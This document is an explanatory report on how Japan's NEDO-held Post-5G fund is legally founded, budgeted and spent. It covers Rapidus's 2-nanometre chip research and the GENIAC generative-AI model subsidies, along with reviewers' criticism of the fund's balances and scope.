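# NEDO's Post-5G fund and how it finances GENIAC, Japan's generative-AI model programme

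## What the Post-5G fund is and the law it rests on

The Post-5G fund is public money that Japan spends on research and development in communication networks, semiconductors and, more recently, generative AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the fund's policy and pays into it. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state agency that finances research by companies, universities and institutes, holds and spends the money. On 1 May 2026 the fund amounted to about 2.9 trillion yen, according to NEDO's *産業技術・環境・産業標準政策推進研究開発等事業費補助金（ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発基金補助金）交付要綱及び実施要領* (2026), a public notice of the fund's basic terms.

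Most of this money goes to Rapidus, a company founded in August 2022 with backing from large Japanese firms. It is building a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, and plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, one of the most advanced generations, from the second half of fiscal 2027. NEDO took Rapidus on as a research project in November 2022. The government has since approved up to about 2.4 trillion yen for the company's research, according to METI's mid-term evaluation, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業（AI 基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業）中間評価報告書* (2026).

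GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, uses much less of the same fund. Under this programme, which started in February 2024, METI and NEDO subsidise computing power and data for developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Its first three rounds covered 53 projects, including models for drug discovery, self-driving cars and customer support.

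### Post-5G and the origin of the fund

5G, the fifth generation of mobile communication, reached the market around 2020, at first mainly as a faster way to carry data. METI uses "post-5G" for 5G with two other features strengthened: very low latency (almost no delay between sending and receiving a signal) and the capacity for many simultaneous connections. A factory could use the low latency to steer robots by radio and the extra connections to link thousands of sensors. The term does not refer to 6G. METI cites Releases 15 to 17 from 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile specifications, as an example of the standards its network projects follow, and all three are 5G releases.

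METI justified the public money on industrial grounds. Japanese companies held a combined 2.3% of the world market for large base stations in 2022, and Japan had no capacity to make advanced logic chips, according to METI's yearly review of the project, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業* (2024). METI feared that carmakers and factories would come to depend on foreign networks, and that Japan's strong makers of chip materials and equipment would follow chip production abroad.

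METI traces the fund to the 32nd meeting of the Council on Investments for the Future, a government body on growth policy, which it dates to 29 October 2018. (METI may have meant 2019, which would put the meeting five weeks before the cabinet acted.) The council observed that three foreign firms held 80% of the base-station market, that some Japanese makers remained, and that only foreign companies could produce the chips post-5G systems would need. On 5 December 2019 the cabinet adopted an economic package that made post-5G systems and advanced chip manufacturing a national project. The first money came from a supplementary budget that the Diet enacted on 30 January 2020.

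Chip manufacturing was therefore in the fund's founding decision, more than two years before Rapidus existed. Foundation models were not.

### Why a fund and not a yearly budget

Japanese ministries normally have to spend their money within the fiscal year, which runs from April to March, and unspent money lapses unless they get permission to carry it over. A multi-year fund (*kikin*) avoids this because METI pays NEDO once, and NEDO spends the money over several years. For example, the supplementary budget of January 2020 provided 110 billion yen with two months of the fiscal year left, and NEDO spent none of it before the year closed.

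METI counts its money as fully used once it reaches NEDO, so its execution rate does not measure spending on projects. For fiscal 2023, METI recorded a 100% execution rate on a transfer of 677 billion yen, while NEDO spent 243 billion yen from the fund on projects that year.

METI gives its reasons in a separate account of the fund's finances, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業* (2024). Companies worldwide are still finding uses for post-5G systems by trial and error, and digital technology, including generative AI, keeps changing, so the research may have to change too. Chip manufacturing is so difficult that developers may have to redo steps or change their schedules. METI concludes that it cannot forecast each year's costs, and that companies will commit for the long term only if the state can pay as the work advances.

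METI's spending forecasts have been poor. It expected projects to spend 129 billion yen in fiscal 2022, but they spent 43% less. In fiscal 2023 they spent 27% less than forecast. METI attributes these gaps largely to slow preparation of calls and slow contract negotiations, and also to the progress of projects. The gaps therefore support the claim that yearly costs are hard to predict, but they are weaker evidence that technical uncertainty is the cause.

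### The legal chain

To keep public money for later years, an agency like NEDO needs a general law that allows such funds, a clause in its own founding act, and a mandate for the work being funded.

The general law is the Act on Revitalization of Science, Technology and the Creation of Innovation (Act No. 63 of 2008). Its Article 27-2, in the text reproduced by MEXT (2021), the ministry of education and science, allows certain agencies to set up a fund for "specified open-call research and development operations". Open-call means that the agency invites proposals publicly. The work must meet both of these conditions:

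- It concerns advanced research that will underpin Japan's future economy and society, or research meant to create innovative technology, and it is especially advanced and urgent.
- It runs over several fiscal years, special circumstances apply (for example, yearly costs are hard to foresee and spending must be flexible), and stable and efficient work requires the money to be in place beforehand.

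METI's reasons for a fund follow the second condition almost word for word. Article 27-2 also requires the agency to return interest and other income to the fund, and it restricts how the agency may invest idle money. A money trust, for instance, is allowed only if the principal is guaranteed. An annexed table names the five agencies that may hold such a fund, which are NEDO and four others that finance medical research, basic science, academic research and agriculture.

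This power was fairly new when METI used it. The act as amended to May 2016, reproduced under its older name in NIBIOHN's *研究開発システムの改革の推進等による研究開発能力の強化及び研究開発等の効率的推進等に関する法律* (2008), has no Article 27-2 in its table of contents.

Article 27-2 works only through each agency's own act. For NEDO, this is Article 16-3, paragraph 1, of the NEDO Act (Act No. 145 of 2002), which METI cites together with Article 27-2 as its ground for placing the fund there. A comparable clause for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) illustrates the procedure. Under it, the minister first writes the fund's work into the agency's medium- to long-term goals. The agency then sets up the fund and must keep a separate account, and the government may pay subsidies into the fund within the limits of the budget. The goals are governed by the General Rules Act for such agencies. Under Article 35-4 of that act, which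 appears in METI's *関係条文*, the minister sets the goals for a period of five to seven years, instructs the agency to meet them and publishes them.

NEDO's mandate for the Post-5G project comes from Article 15 of the NEDO Act, which lists the agency's operations. METI and NEDO cite items 2, 3 and 9 of its first paragraph. Article 4 sets out NEDO's purpose, which determines how wide these operations can be. In the 2009 text on the government's translation site, Japanese Law Translation's *独立行政法人新エネルギー・産業技術総合開発機構法* (2002), that purpose covers energy technologies and "mining and manufacturing technology". NEDO is to carry out research in these fields using private-sector capabilities, promote private companies' research, and encourage the use of the results. METI evidently reads the field broadly, since the fund pays for network software and AI models as well as machinery.

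Article 16-4, the next clause of the NEDO Act, provides for a separate "specified semiconductor fund", as the extracts in METI's *国立研究開発法人新エネルギー・産業技術総合開発機構法施行令の一部を改正する政令案 参照条文* (2022) show. NEDO also holds this fund, which subsidises factory investment by chipmakers such as TSMC, Kioxia and Micron, whereas the Post-5G fund pays for research and development.

In return for multi-year funding, NEDO must send the minister a report on the fund within six months of the end of each fiscal year, under Article 27-3 of the 2008 act. METI's grant rules also require it to report balances, spending and awards by 30 June, repay any amount the minister finds excessive, and return what is left when the project ends.

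These reports include the fund's holding ratio, which is its balance divided by the money it still needs. METI calculated a ratio of exactly 1.00 for the end of fiscal 2023, when the balance was about 1.1 trillion yen. But the needs included 211 billion yen for research on which METI expected to invite proposals later. An estimate of this kind can be adjusted to fit almost any balance, so the ratio is a weak check on whether the fund holds too much.

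### What the law leaves to METI

Article 27-2 does not specify any technology. The same paragraph is also the legal basis for a fund for medical and vaccine research at the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, according to AMED's *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱に基づく基本的事項の公表* (2024). In practice, METI's research and development plan determines what the Post-5G fund may pay for, listing the eligible subjects and the targets for each. METI revises the plan after consulting outside experts, chiefly in its strategy council for semiconductors and digital industry. METI screens proposals for their fit with the policy, a NEDO committee judges their technical merit, and NEDO manages the selected projects.

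NEDO describes four parts in its current English overview of the project.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Post-5G information and communication systems | Core networks, transmission, base stations, computing at the network's edge, terminals, distributed computing, computing technologies | Entrustment, subsidy |
| 2. Manufacturing technologies for advanced semiconductors | Making and packaging chips, lithography, memory, chip design, measurement | Subsidy, entrustment |
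| 3. Feasibility studies | Early research related to parts 1 and 2 | Entrustment, subsidy |
| 4. Human resource development | Training in advanced chip design and in the industrial use of quantum computing | Entrustment |

Rapidus belongs to part 2. GENIAC's model subsidies come under part 1 as theme g3, which METI later added to the computing technologies. The feasibility studies have the longest time horizon. According to NEDO's *Research and Development Project of the Enhanced Infrastructures*, they include technologies that may not be ready for the market in the post-5G era but could matter towards its end or in the next generation.

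Entrustment (*itaku*) is a contract in which NEDO commissions research and pays for it. A subsidy (*hojo* or *josei*) covers a set share, usually one half or two thirds, of the cost of the recipient's own project, and the recipient pays the rest. In 2023, outside reviewers pressed for more private money, and METI then agreed to fund new themes by subsidy in principle and to use entrustment only where truly necessary.

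Quantum computing shows most clearly how much discretion the law leaves METI. Under the existing statutes, METI added 49.5 billion yen for quantum computing to the fund from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. In *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業(量子コンピュータの産業化に向けた開発)* (2025), METI linked quantum computers to the fund's purpose by calling them a new computing technology that will also be important in post-5G systems. On that reasoning, almost any advanced form of computing could qualify.

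In the 2023 review, one reviewer said the link between post-5G and advanced chips was hard to understand, and that the chip work might fit better with METI's support for chip factories. METI answered that industry needs both communications and chips in order to digitise, and that the two have to develop together. By 2026 the criticism was about the project's name. Hideki Wakabayashi, a professor at Kumamoto University and a member of the evaluation panel, called "post-5G" a legacy label that could mislead, and proposed a title built on AI, computing, networks and semiconductors. METI replied that it would consider a more suitable name. It had already added AI foundation models and advanced semiconductors, in brackets, to the project's title.

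### The end date

The fund at first had no fixed end date. When reviewers asked for one in 2023, METI declined, arguing that some projects involved foreign partners and that publishing a date could weaken Japan's position in negotiations with them. METI set dates after the government's council on administrative reform adopted common rules for reviewing all such funds in December 2023. NEDO is to stop taking new applications on 31 March 2028, and the project is to end on 29 March 2030, at the close of fiscal 2029. METI allowed for exceptions where a foreign partner's schedule requires different dates. Funding for quantum computing ends earlier, in March 2028.

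The fund may continue past 2030. In the June 2026 evaluation, Wakabayashi objected to a single end date for technologies that will keep developing, and argued that the fund had to continue. METI replied that it would consider when to end the project, and that an extension was an option. Article 27-2 sets no maximum term for a fund, so an extension would probably require a government decision but no change to that article.

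## The fund's budget additions from 2019 to 2026

Japan budgeted nearly 2.8 trillion yen for the main part of the Post-5G project between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2025, and the initial budget for fiscal 2026 added 673.8 billion yen. Spending lagged well behind the budget, and NEDO made more than half of its spending over those seven years in fiscal 2025.

The budget and spending figures through fiscal 2025 come from METI's June 2026 evaluation. The last column is total additions minus total spending, and it leaves out interest and other small income.

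| Fiscal year | Budgeted (billion yen) | Type of budget | Spent (billion yen) | Left at year end (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 110.0 | Supplementary | 0.0 | 110.0 |
| 2020 | 90.0 | Supplementary | 15.1 | 184.9 |
| 2021 | 110.0 | Supplementary | 42.7 | 252.2 |
| 2022 | 485.0 | Supplementary | 73.9 | 663.3 |
| 2023 | 677.3 | Supplementary | 231.9 | 1,108.7 |
| 2024 | 990.2 | Supplementary | 656.9 | 1,442.0 |
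| 2025 | 313.4 | Initial and supplementary | 1,266.2 | 489.2 |
| Total, 2019–2025 | 2,775.9 | | 2,286.7 | 489.2 |
| 2026 | 673.8 | Initial | – | – |

In its 2024 account of the fund, METI reported fiscal 2023 spending of 244.8 billion yen and a closing balance of 1,095.5 billion yen. The spending figure is 12.9 billion yen higher than the one in the evaluation, so the balances in the table are approximate.

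### What drove the increases

At first, most projects were in communications. In fiscal 2020 NEDO selected 34 communications projects and one chip project, according to METI's slides for a public review in June 2024. In fiscal 2022 it selected three communications projects and six chip projects, including Rapidus.

The budget rose sharply for the first time in fiscal 2022, from 110 billion to 485 billion yen. The cabinet adopted an economic package on 28 October 2022, and NEDO took on Rapidus the next month. METI had expected 22 new projects that fiscal year, with awards worth 105 billion yen. NEDO took on only nine, but by the 2024 review their awards had reached 852 billion yen, largely because METI increased the Rapidus award year by year.

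Later additions followed the yearly ceilings that METI set for Rapidus, which rose from 260 billion yen for fiscal 2023 to 802.5 billion for fiscal 2025. Each supplementary budget came late in the fiscal year, so it mainly paid for the following year. AI accounted for little of the growth; the generative-AI line in the fiscal 2023 addition, for instance, was 29 billion yen.

The fall to 313.4 billion yen in fiscal 2025 was mostly due to timing. That year METI began to finance the fund from the initial budget, which takes effect when the fiscal year starts. The first such addition was 161.7 billion yen, and the next, for fiscal 2026, was 673.8 billion. In April 2026 METI approved 631.5 billion for Rapidus's work that year. Under the old pattern, much of the fiscal 2026 addition would have come a few months earlier, in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. Supplementary budgets have still supplied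 about three quarters of the main project's money since 2019.

### Where the money came from

On 1 May 2026 NEDO published the fund's total, as METI's grant rules require. The total was 2,914.9 billion yen, from four kinds of subsidy. The right-hand column below matches each subsidy to the additions in the budget documents.

| Source | Amount (billion yen) | Additions that match it (billion yen) |
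|---|---|---|
| General industrial-technology subsidy | 1,503.5 | 1,366.5 in fiscal 2019–2023, 137.0 later |
| GX money | 491.1 | 75.0 in fiscal 2022, 28.1 in 2023, 157.6 in 2024, 230.4 in 2025 |
| Energy-efficiency subsidy | 2.7 | 2.7 in fiscal 2023 |
| Advanced semiconductor and AI subsidy | 917.5 | About 832.6 in fiscal 2024, 85.0 in 2025 |

Part of this matching is inference. For the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, METI gives a total of 991.6 billion yen, of which 157.6 billion was GX money. This is slightly more than the evaluation's total, probably because it includes studies that METI commissions directly, outside the fund. For the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, METI gives 153.7 billion yen, of which 80.2 billion was GX money.

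The fund's initial budget for fiscal 2025 appears to have combined 11.5 billion yen from the advanced semiconductor and AI subsidy with 150.2 billion yen of GX money. The Finance Ministry's notes on METI's fiscal 2026 budget imply the size of the subsidy, and the split assumes that all of it went to the fund. With this split, the amounts from both funding sources match those published by NEDO to within 0.1 billion yen.

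The government issues GX ("green transformation") bonds and plans to repay them from future charges on carbon emissions. The bonds also finance projects more directly linked to energy, such as light, flexible solar cells and new types of nuclear reactor. METI's case for spending GX money on chips and AI is less direct. When METI described the fiscal 2024 addition, it gave the project the further aim of reconciling a digital society with decarbonisation.

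The AI and semiconductor frame is the government's multi-year support scheme for the two industries. It runs through the energy special account, which is separate from the general budget and has its own revenue. The frame's initial budget rose from 332.8 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 1,239.0 billion in fiscal 2026. According to the Finance Ministry's notes on METI's budget, the fiscal 2026 money comes from:

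- new bonds for advanced semiconductors and AI (787.2 billion yen)
- a transfer from the part of the energy account that also handles GX bonds (394.0 billion yen)
- a transfer from the state's investment account (57.8 billion yen).

The Post-5G fund receives 673.8 billion yen of this. A further 150 billion goes into shares in next-generation chipmaking. Another 387.3 billion pays for a new project to develop multimodal foundation models as a basis for AI in robots and other machines. These models combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. According to METI's fiscal 2026 budget sheets, *ポスト５G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業*, NEDO also manages this project but receives the money as a grant outside the fund. The Finance Ministry counts a grant of exactly this size as GX spending, so GX money now appears to pay for AI models directly.

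The Finance Ministry's notes and METI's budget sheets do not limit what recipients may buy with GX money or money from the frame, including foreign chips and rented cloud computing. METI's separate grant rules for each subsidy may set further conditions.

The budget sheets narrow the kinds of project the fund can support. For the supplementary budgets of fiscal 2024 and 2025, METI described the AI part as foundation models for robotics. For fiscal 2026, it describes AI foundation models in general but lists entrustment as the only form of support, whereas GENIAC's model developers receive subsidies. If METI keeps to this description, those subsidies will have to come from earlier or later additions.

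### Reconciling the totals

NEDO gives the project's total budget as 3,588.7 billion yen, which is the sum of the 2,914.9 billion "fund amount" published on 1 May 2026 and the 673.8 billion in the fiscal 2026 initial budget. The fund amount therefore appears to be all the money METI had paid in since 2020. It cannot be the unspent balance, because NEDO had spent 2,286.7 billion by the end of March 2026. Probably between 490 billion and 630 billion yen remained unspent at that point, depending on how much NEDO had spent on work outside the evaluated budget line.

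The government has approved about 2.35 trillion yen for Rapidus, including the company's fiscal 2026 budget. That is two thirds of the fund's total budget, which also includes fiscal 2026. It is about four fifths of the amount published in May, but that comparison is less fair because the May amount excludes fiscal 2026.

The amount published in May is also 139.0 billion yen higher than the total in METI's evaluation table. About 2 billion yen of the difference seems to come from an error in the table, which lists 313.4 billion for fiscal 2025, although that year's initial and supplementary budgets add up to 315.4 billion. Elsewhere, the evaluation gives a total of 2,777.9 billion, which is consistent with 315.4 billion for that year.

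The remaining 137.0 billion yen falls under the general industrial-technology subsidy and entered the fund after fiscal 2023. Just over a third of it is the 49.5 billion yen that METI added for quantum computing through a separate budget line.

That leaves about 87.5 billion yen unexplained, and both explanations offered here are guesses. The money could be a second addition for quantum computing, although in 2025 METI planned to consider the next one in fiscal 2028. It could also belong to METI's Industrial Machinery Division, which may have its own budget line. NEDO names that division as responsible for the project, along with the two that run the evaluated budget line and the quantum line.

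### Criticism of the fund's balances

The fund's balance grew from 662 billion to 1,095 billion yen in fiscal 2023, which ended in March 2024. NEDO earned only 5.9 million yen from investing the money that year, according to METI. By then the fund had not returned any money to the treasury.

METI defended the project in the public review of June 2024, arguing in part that other governments were spending more. The United States had set aside 39 billion dollars for chip factories and related investment and 11 billion for research over five years, and China's central government had set up chip funds worth more than 12 trillion yen. METI also said that outside experts check each project about once a year. Halfway through, they score it out of 100 to judge whether it should continue. An average of 60 or more normally means that it continues, and an average below 40 normally ends it.

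METI's other argument was about how to divide risk. The state bears the cost where companies cannot yet predict a return, and companies share it where a market is close. For example, NEDO commissions research by NTT and its partners on connecting chips with light because METI expects practical use only in the 2030s. NEDO pays half the cost of Micron's work on high-bandwidth memory, which METI expected to reach the market in the 2020s and to benefit mainly Micron. This argument explains who pays for a project, but it does not justify holding several years' money in advance.

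In their written comments that year, the outside reviewers praised the detail of METI's estimate of future needs, which assigned about 857 billion yen of the balance to projects already selected and to running costs. They did not object to the size of the balance. They criticized how METI measured success, because its short-term and medium-term goals were identical and it had not defined what counted as bringing a technology into business use.

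METI rejected one possible remedy, using projects' halfway targets as the short-term goal. It argued that those targets help experts decide whether a project should continue and are not a simple test of success or failure. On the fund's balance, METI promised to check regularly how much money was needed and to consider returning any excess.

METI's forecasts in the same review were far off. It expected to spend 845 billion yen in fiscal 2024, which would have cut the balance by more than three quarters, to 250 billion, by the end of the year. The forecast included no new money from the state, but the supplementary budget added 990 billion. NEDO also spent only 657 billion, so the balance rose to about 1.4 trillion.

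Kotaro Tatsumi of the Japanese Communist Party brought the criticism to the Diet on 14 February 2025, in the House of Representatives budget committee. His handout, *半導体基金に国費投入 7年間で 5.8兆円 さらに10兆円規模で支援* (Tatsumi, 2025), reported state payments of 5.8 trillion yen into "semiconductor funds" over seven years and a balance of 3.3842 trillion yen in those funds in fiscal 2023. Tatsumi asked whether another 10 trillion yen would follow.

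The balance in the handout covers the Post-5G fund, the fund for chip factories and a group of funds for economic security. The Post-5G fund held about a third of that balance. METI gave the same general answer to such criticism as it had in 2024, that it cannot forecast yearly costs and that companies need a long-term commitment.

In fiscal 2024 and 2025 NEDO spent about 1.9 trillion yen, far more than the Post-5G fund's entire balance in March 2024, which weakens the criticism that the fund's money was going unused. But the Diet had approved much of that money well before NEDO needed it. Because METI switched to initial budgets, the Diet now votes on Rapidus's money closer to when NEDO spends it.

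Tatsumi also attached the March 2021 member list of the strategy council that advises METI on the research and development plan. Tetsuro Higashi, now chairman of Rapidus, chaired the council. Its members included the heads of Tokyo Electron, Fujitsu and Rakuten Mobile, and the fund has paid all three companies. METI checks for conflicts of interest when it appoints the experts who select and review projects, but the council advises earlier, when METI decides which technologies the fund will support. The council first met more than a year before Rapidus existed, and the list alone does not show that any member influenced an award.

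## Why AI model training was placed in a telecommunications fund

METI opened the Post-5G fund to AI model training in autumn 2023 by adding theme g3 to the fund's research and development plan. Its official reason was that generative AI would be a "killer application" of the post-5G era, meaning a use attractive enough to make people adopt the underlying technology. METI did not explain in the plan or its call documents why it chose this fund over another funding source. The timing and terms of the first call suggest practical motives. The fund already held money, NEDO already ran calls, and METI could add a theme without asking the Diet.

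### How theme g3 entered the plan

Theme g3 belongs to item (g) of the plan, which covers computing technologies. METI justified the item on the grounds that self-driving cars, smart factories and logistics were expected to need more processing than conventional cloud servers could supply. It therefore proposed to network supercomputers, AI computers and quantum computers and treat them as part of the post-5G system.

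Under theme g1, NEDO commissions software that lets a quantum computer and a supercomputer share a calculation. Current quantum computers make many errors, so the supercomputer has to control them, correct their results and do the parts it handles better. Theme g2 covers chips, servers and data centres that run AI with less electricity and space. METI allowed each proposal under either theme up to five years of work and up to 20 billion yen, though for g1 the 20 billion yen limit covered only the period until the first review.

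Theme g3 extended the item from computers to AI models. In the plan of 10 November 2023, METI argues that computing capacity is not enough and that Japan must also develop foundation models, the core technology of generative AI. METI seems to have inserted generative AI into an older text. The plan's part on chips has almost the same sentence about growing demand for computing, but doesn't list generative AI among the examples.

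The exact date of the revision is uncertain because the last entry in the plan's list of revisions has placeholders for the month and day. That entry mentions only new themes for post-5G systems, but METI probably added g3 in the same revision, because the plan has the same date as NEDO's first call, which METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI Foundation* (2023) announced on 10 November.

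METI had written most of the text by 22 September, when it published a nearly identical rationale in a survey of possible applicants. By then, it had settled the scheme's outline with an expert committee and expected NEDO to open the call in late October.

The theme covered language models, image and multimodal models, models for particular fields, and further training of existing models. METI gave priority to large language models because it expected them to have the widest uses and to produce knowledge and skilled people that other projects could draw on.

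### METI's stated reasons

METI's argument in the plan has four steps:

1. Generative AI can do creative work that earlier AI could not, so it will greatly affect industry and daily life. This makes it a killer application for post-5G systems.
2. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel that advises the government, urged Japan to build its own research and development capability in generative AI as fast as possible.
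3. Foundation models underlie the many specialised models used in AI services, so Japan's ability to develop them could determine how widely it can use generative AI and what it can invent with it.
4. The field is too young for the state to choose the right models or developers in advance. METI should therefore invite ideas widely and then narrow the group it supports.

Only the first step connects AI to telecommunications, and it is the weakest. METI did not identify which feature of post-5G networks generative AI needs. A developer can train a language model inside a data centre without using a mobile network. The connection is closer when a car or robot uses a model over a network, because delays matter, but METI gave priority to general language models.

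The council's paper comes closer to an argument for a flexible fund. In it, the council warned that conventional government support would struggle with a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, and called for fast, flexible help that respects the market. METI quoted these passages to support faster action on AI, so reading them as a reason for choosing the Post-5G fund is an inference.

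The official reasoning changed little over the next year and a half. Before the 2025 call, METI's notice *「競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* repeated the killer-application argument and the council's advice. The call itself, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), described the work as computing technology for systems especially important to post-5G performance. That description fits the servers in theme g2 better than the models in theme g3.

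In a September 2024 presentation to the cloud industry, METI made a different case. It began with Japan's "digital deficit", the amount by which the country's payments abroad for digital services exceed its earnings from them. The deficit reached 5.4 trillion yen in 2023, up 0.5 trillion in a year. METI warned that it would grow if Japan could not build its own computing capacity or use its industrial data, because the country would depend on foreign AI. This argument for subsidising Japanese models is more direct and does not depend on telecommunications.

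### The fiscal 2023 AI package

The fiscal 2023 supplementary budget divided 185.6 billion yen for AI among three recipients. Model development received less than a sixth of it.

| Recipient | Amount (billion yen) | Purpose | What the money could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-5G fund | 29.0 | AI development | Research and development; for g3 projects, at first only the use of computers |
| Economic security fund | 116.6 | Private computing centres | Companies' investment in equipment and facilities |
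| AIST | 40.0 | Public computing | The institute's own computing facilities |

In its budget sheet for the Post-5G fund, METI listed generative-AI foundation models alongside core networks, transmission and base stations, and again called generative AI a killer application.

The economic security fund is based on a different law, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The act lets the state subsidise companies that secure the supply of goods it has designated as critical, including cloud computing. In an overview of its support for chips, METI describes the fund as paying for capital investment. A company's new computing centre fits the fund because the company can use it for any customer, not only those doing research.

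The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute, runs an AI supercomputer open to outside users. The state could therefore expand a public supercomputer through AIST without choosing a private operator.

METI's plan restricted the use of the Post-5G money more than the law required. The fund can pay for research equipment, since the plan lets chip projects equip clean rooms. But for model developers, METI limited the subsidy to the cost of using computers, later adding the cost of outside contractors who prepare data.

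The aim was probably to subsidise both the supply of computing and the demand for it, with one fund helping companies build computing centres and the other helping developers rent capacity. METI did not require developers to use a subsidised centre, but for the 2025 call it barred them from obtaining computing from universities and public research institutes, which appears to exclude AIST's supercomputer.

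### Practical reasons for using the fund

The date of the first call is the strongest evidence for a practical motive. NEDO opened the call on 10 November 2023, before the Diet enacted the supplementary budget on 29 November. In the plan, METI capped total support for g3 recipients at 8.4 billion yen and noted that later budget measures might raise this amount. The 8.4 billion must therefore have already been in the fund, which held about 663 billion yen at the end of March 2023. A new programme with no money of its own would have had to wait for the budget.

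For fiscal 2024, METI requested a separate budget of 370 million yen for foundation models. The money was for a new three-year programme that would gradually narrow its support to developers able to compete worldwide. METI justified the request by the need to understand how foundation models work and to build a domestic industry, and did not cite post-5G as a reason. The amount was less than a twentieth of what the Post-5G fund offered in its first AI call, so the programme was too small to replace theme g3.

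The fund's existing legal basis also saved time because METI could add AI by revising the plan. It had already revised the plan eight times in 2023 before the last, undated revision. Under the plan, METI is to add or change subjects as technology and markets develop.

NEDO already had application forms, grant rules and a two-stage review in place, and it aimed to choose recipients within 55 days after a call for proposals closed. METI could therefore plan for a survey in September, a call in October and projects starting in January. GENIAC began in February 2024, slightly later than planned.

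In the 2026 evaluation, METI said it had chosen NEDO to hold the fund because NEDO had experience with advanced research and could manage contracts and check whether projects need the money. METI gave these reasons for the whole fund, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a safe one.

Multi-year money mattered less for the computing contracts. METI planned the first projects to run for about six months from January 2024, past the end of the fiscal year on 31 March, which the fund allowed without a carry-over. But METI scheduled the 2025 projects from August to the following February, within a single fiscal year, so a yearly budget could have paid for them.

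The fund did not give developers long computing contracts either. In the 2025 round, they could claim only for computing used during the six-month project, under contracts signed after NEDO had approved the grant. The main benefit of multi-year money was that NEDO could hold calls when METI wanted them. For example, it opened the 2025 call on 14 March, before the new fiscal year began.

METI also had to write several exceptions for g3, because it had designed the fund for longer projects. Most communications projects could last three years and most chip projects five. METI exempted g3 from the halfway review and from setting midpoint targets, and it wrote separate rules for how much recipients had to pay. g3 did not suit the fund's usual rules, which suggests that METI valued the fund for its speed and flexibility.

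METI paid for related work through another existing provision in the plan, which allows NEDO to commission surveys of technology and markets. By June 2024, METI had listed four surveys on generative AI under this provision, with ceilings totalling 4.2 billion yen. The work included building new datasets and testing ways for companies to share data with AI developers. Surveys of chips and networks on the same list had ceilings of 15 million to 60 million yen. Much of the AI work was thus closer to development than to an ordinary survey.

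### How well AI fits the fund

The target for developers under theme g3 is to show a sufficient advantage over foreign models, for instance on a benchmark or in machine translation. They do not have to show that their models work with post-5G networks. By contrast, a theme on distributed computing requires tests on at least two real services expected from post-5G, one of which must use the network's low latency.

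In the 2025 call, NEDO judged proposals on novelty, technical targets, feasibility, experience, openness and plans for practical use. Proposals also had to match the research and development plan, but none of the other criteria concerned communications. An AI project could therefore meet the fund's formal conditions without contributing to a network.

AI has nevertheless come to account for many of the fund's projects. By June 2026, METI counted 115 projects, excluding feasibility studies, and 57 of them were under item (g). Those 57, nearly all of them GENIAC projects, were also most of the 88 projects in the part of the plan named after post-5G systems. These figures count projects rather than spending, so they do not show whether AI is the fund's main expense.

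The reviewers in the 2026 evaluation accepted the wider scope but wanted METI to explain it better. Four of the five working group members who rated the project's position and significance gave it the top grade.

Wakabayashi supported the project but objected to its name, which he thought no longer matched the work. He praised METI for adapting a plan drawn up before the rise of generative AI, saying it had followed changes in technology and world politics, consulted carefully and still acted in time. He has attended all 15 meetings of METI's strategy council, so he is not a detached observer.

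Emiko Hamada, a director of the company NGK, said conditions had moved far from the original idea of post-5G, citing the communications performance that data centres now need. She asked METI to redefine the project's position, describe its future and make it consistent with related programmes. Wakabayashi had a similar concern about overlap and pointed to research on optical chips and efficient processors under Japan's separate Green Innovation fund.

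In reply to Hamada, METI pointed to a diagram of post-5G and promised to develop data centres and other technologies together with communications. It said it also regularly checks projects against market trends and revises them when needed. To address overlap, it promised to improve cooperation and clarify how the programmes relate. These replies broaden the meaning of post-5G but leave its limits unclear, so they do not fully answer her request.

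In the same evaluation, METI gave a better reason for keeping AI and communications together. It said that as generative AI spreads, networks will help determine how well the computing system itself performs. METI plans to shift its communications research towards fast optical links within and between data centres, and towards mobile networks for AI-controlled machines.

METI now presents networks as a component of AI computing, whereas in 2023 it presented AI as a use for post-5G networks. The newer argument is a good reason to fund networks and AI computing together, but a weaker reason to fund every kind of foundation model, because a model for drug discovery or customer support does not improve the network it runs on.

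METI has promised to consider a new name. A name that included AI would describe the projects more accurately, but the plan would still determine which models the fund could support.

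## How the fund pays Rapidus and GENIAC's developers

NEDO pays Rapidus by entrustment, covering the cost of its research up to a ceiling that METI approves each year. It pays GENIAC's developers by subsidy, mainly for computing. For fiscal 2026, METI approved up to 631.5 billion yen for Rapidus, while the 24 winners of GENIAC's 2025 round shared at most 10 billion yen.

### From call to final assessment

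METI and then NEDO screen the proposals for both kinds of project. In the 2025 GENIAC round, applicants could submit proposals from 14 March to 8 May. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau planned to screen them in early June, and NEDO's expert panel planned to meet in mid-June. A separate NEDO committee on contracts and grants would then make the final choice, checking each applicant's finances and staff as well as the proposal. NEDO expected to award the grants in late July, for projects of about six months.

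Applicants could improve their chances by letting outside users try the model during the project, and they earned extra points for promising to raise wages. Each had to commit to developing foundation models in Japan over the long term, for example by basing its main development team there. Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies could still apply.

NEDO selected Rapidus twice, in November 2022 for work on making 2-nanometre chips and in April 2024 for work on packaging them. The chipmaking project runs to the end of fiscal 2027 and the packaging project to the end of fiscal 2029.

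Once work begins, NEDO checks every project's progress monthly, according to METI. A committee that includes academics, consultants and analysts reviews the projects each year and may recommend changes. At the halfway review, or stage gate, a panel scores each project's research plan, progress and novelty, as well as its business strategy, steps towards a product and competitive position. Outside experts assess the results at the end, and NEDO then follows up on commercial use.

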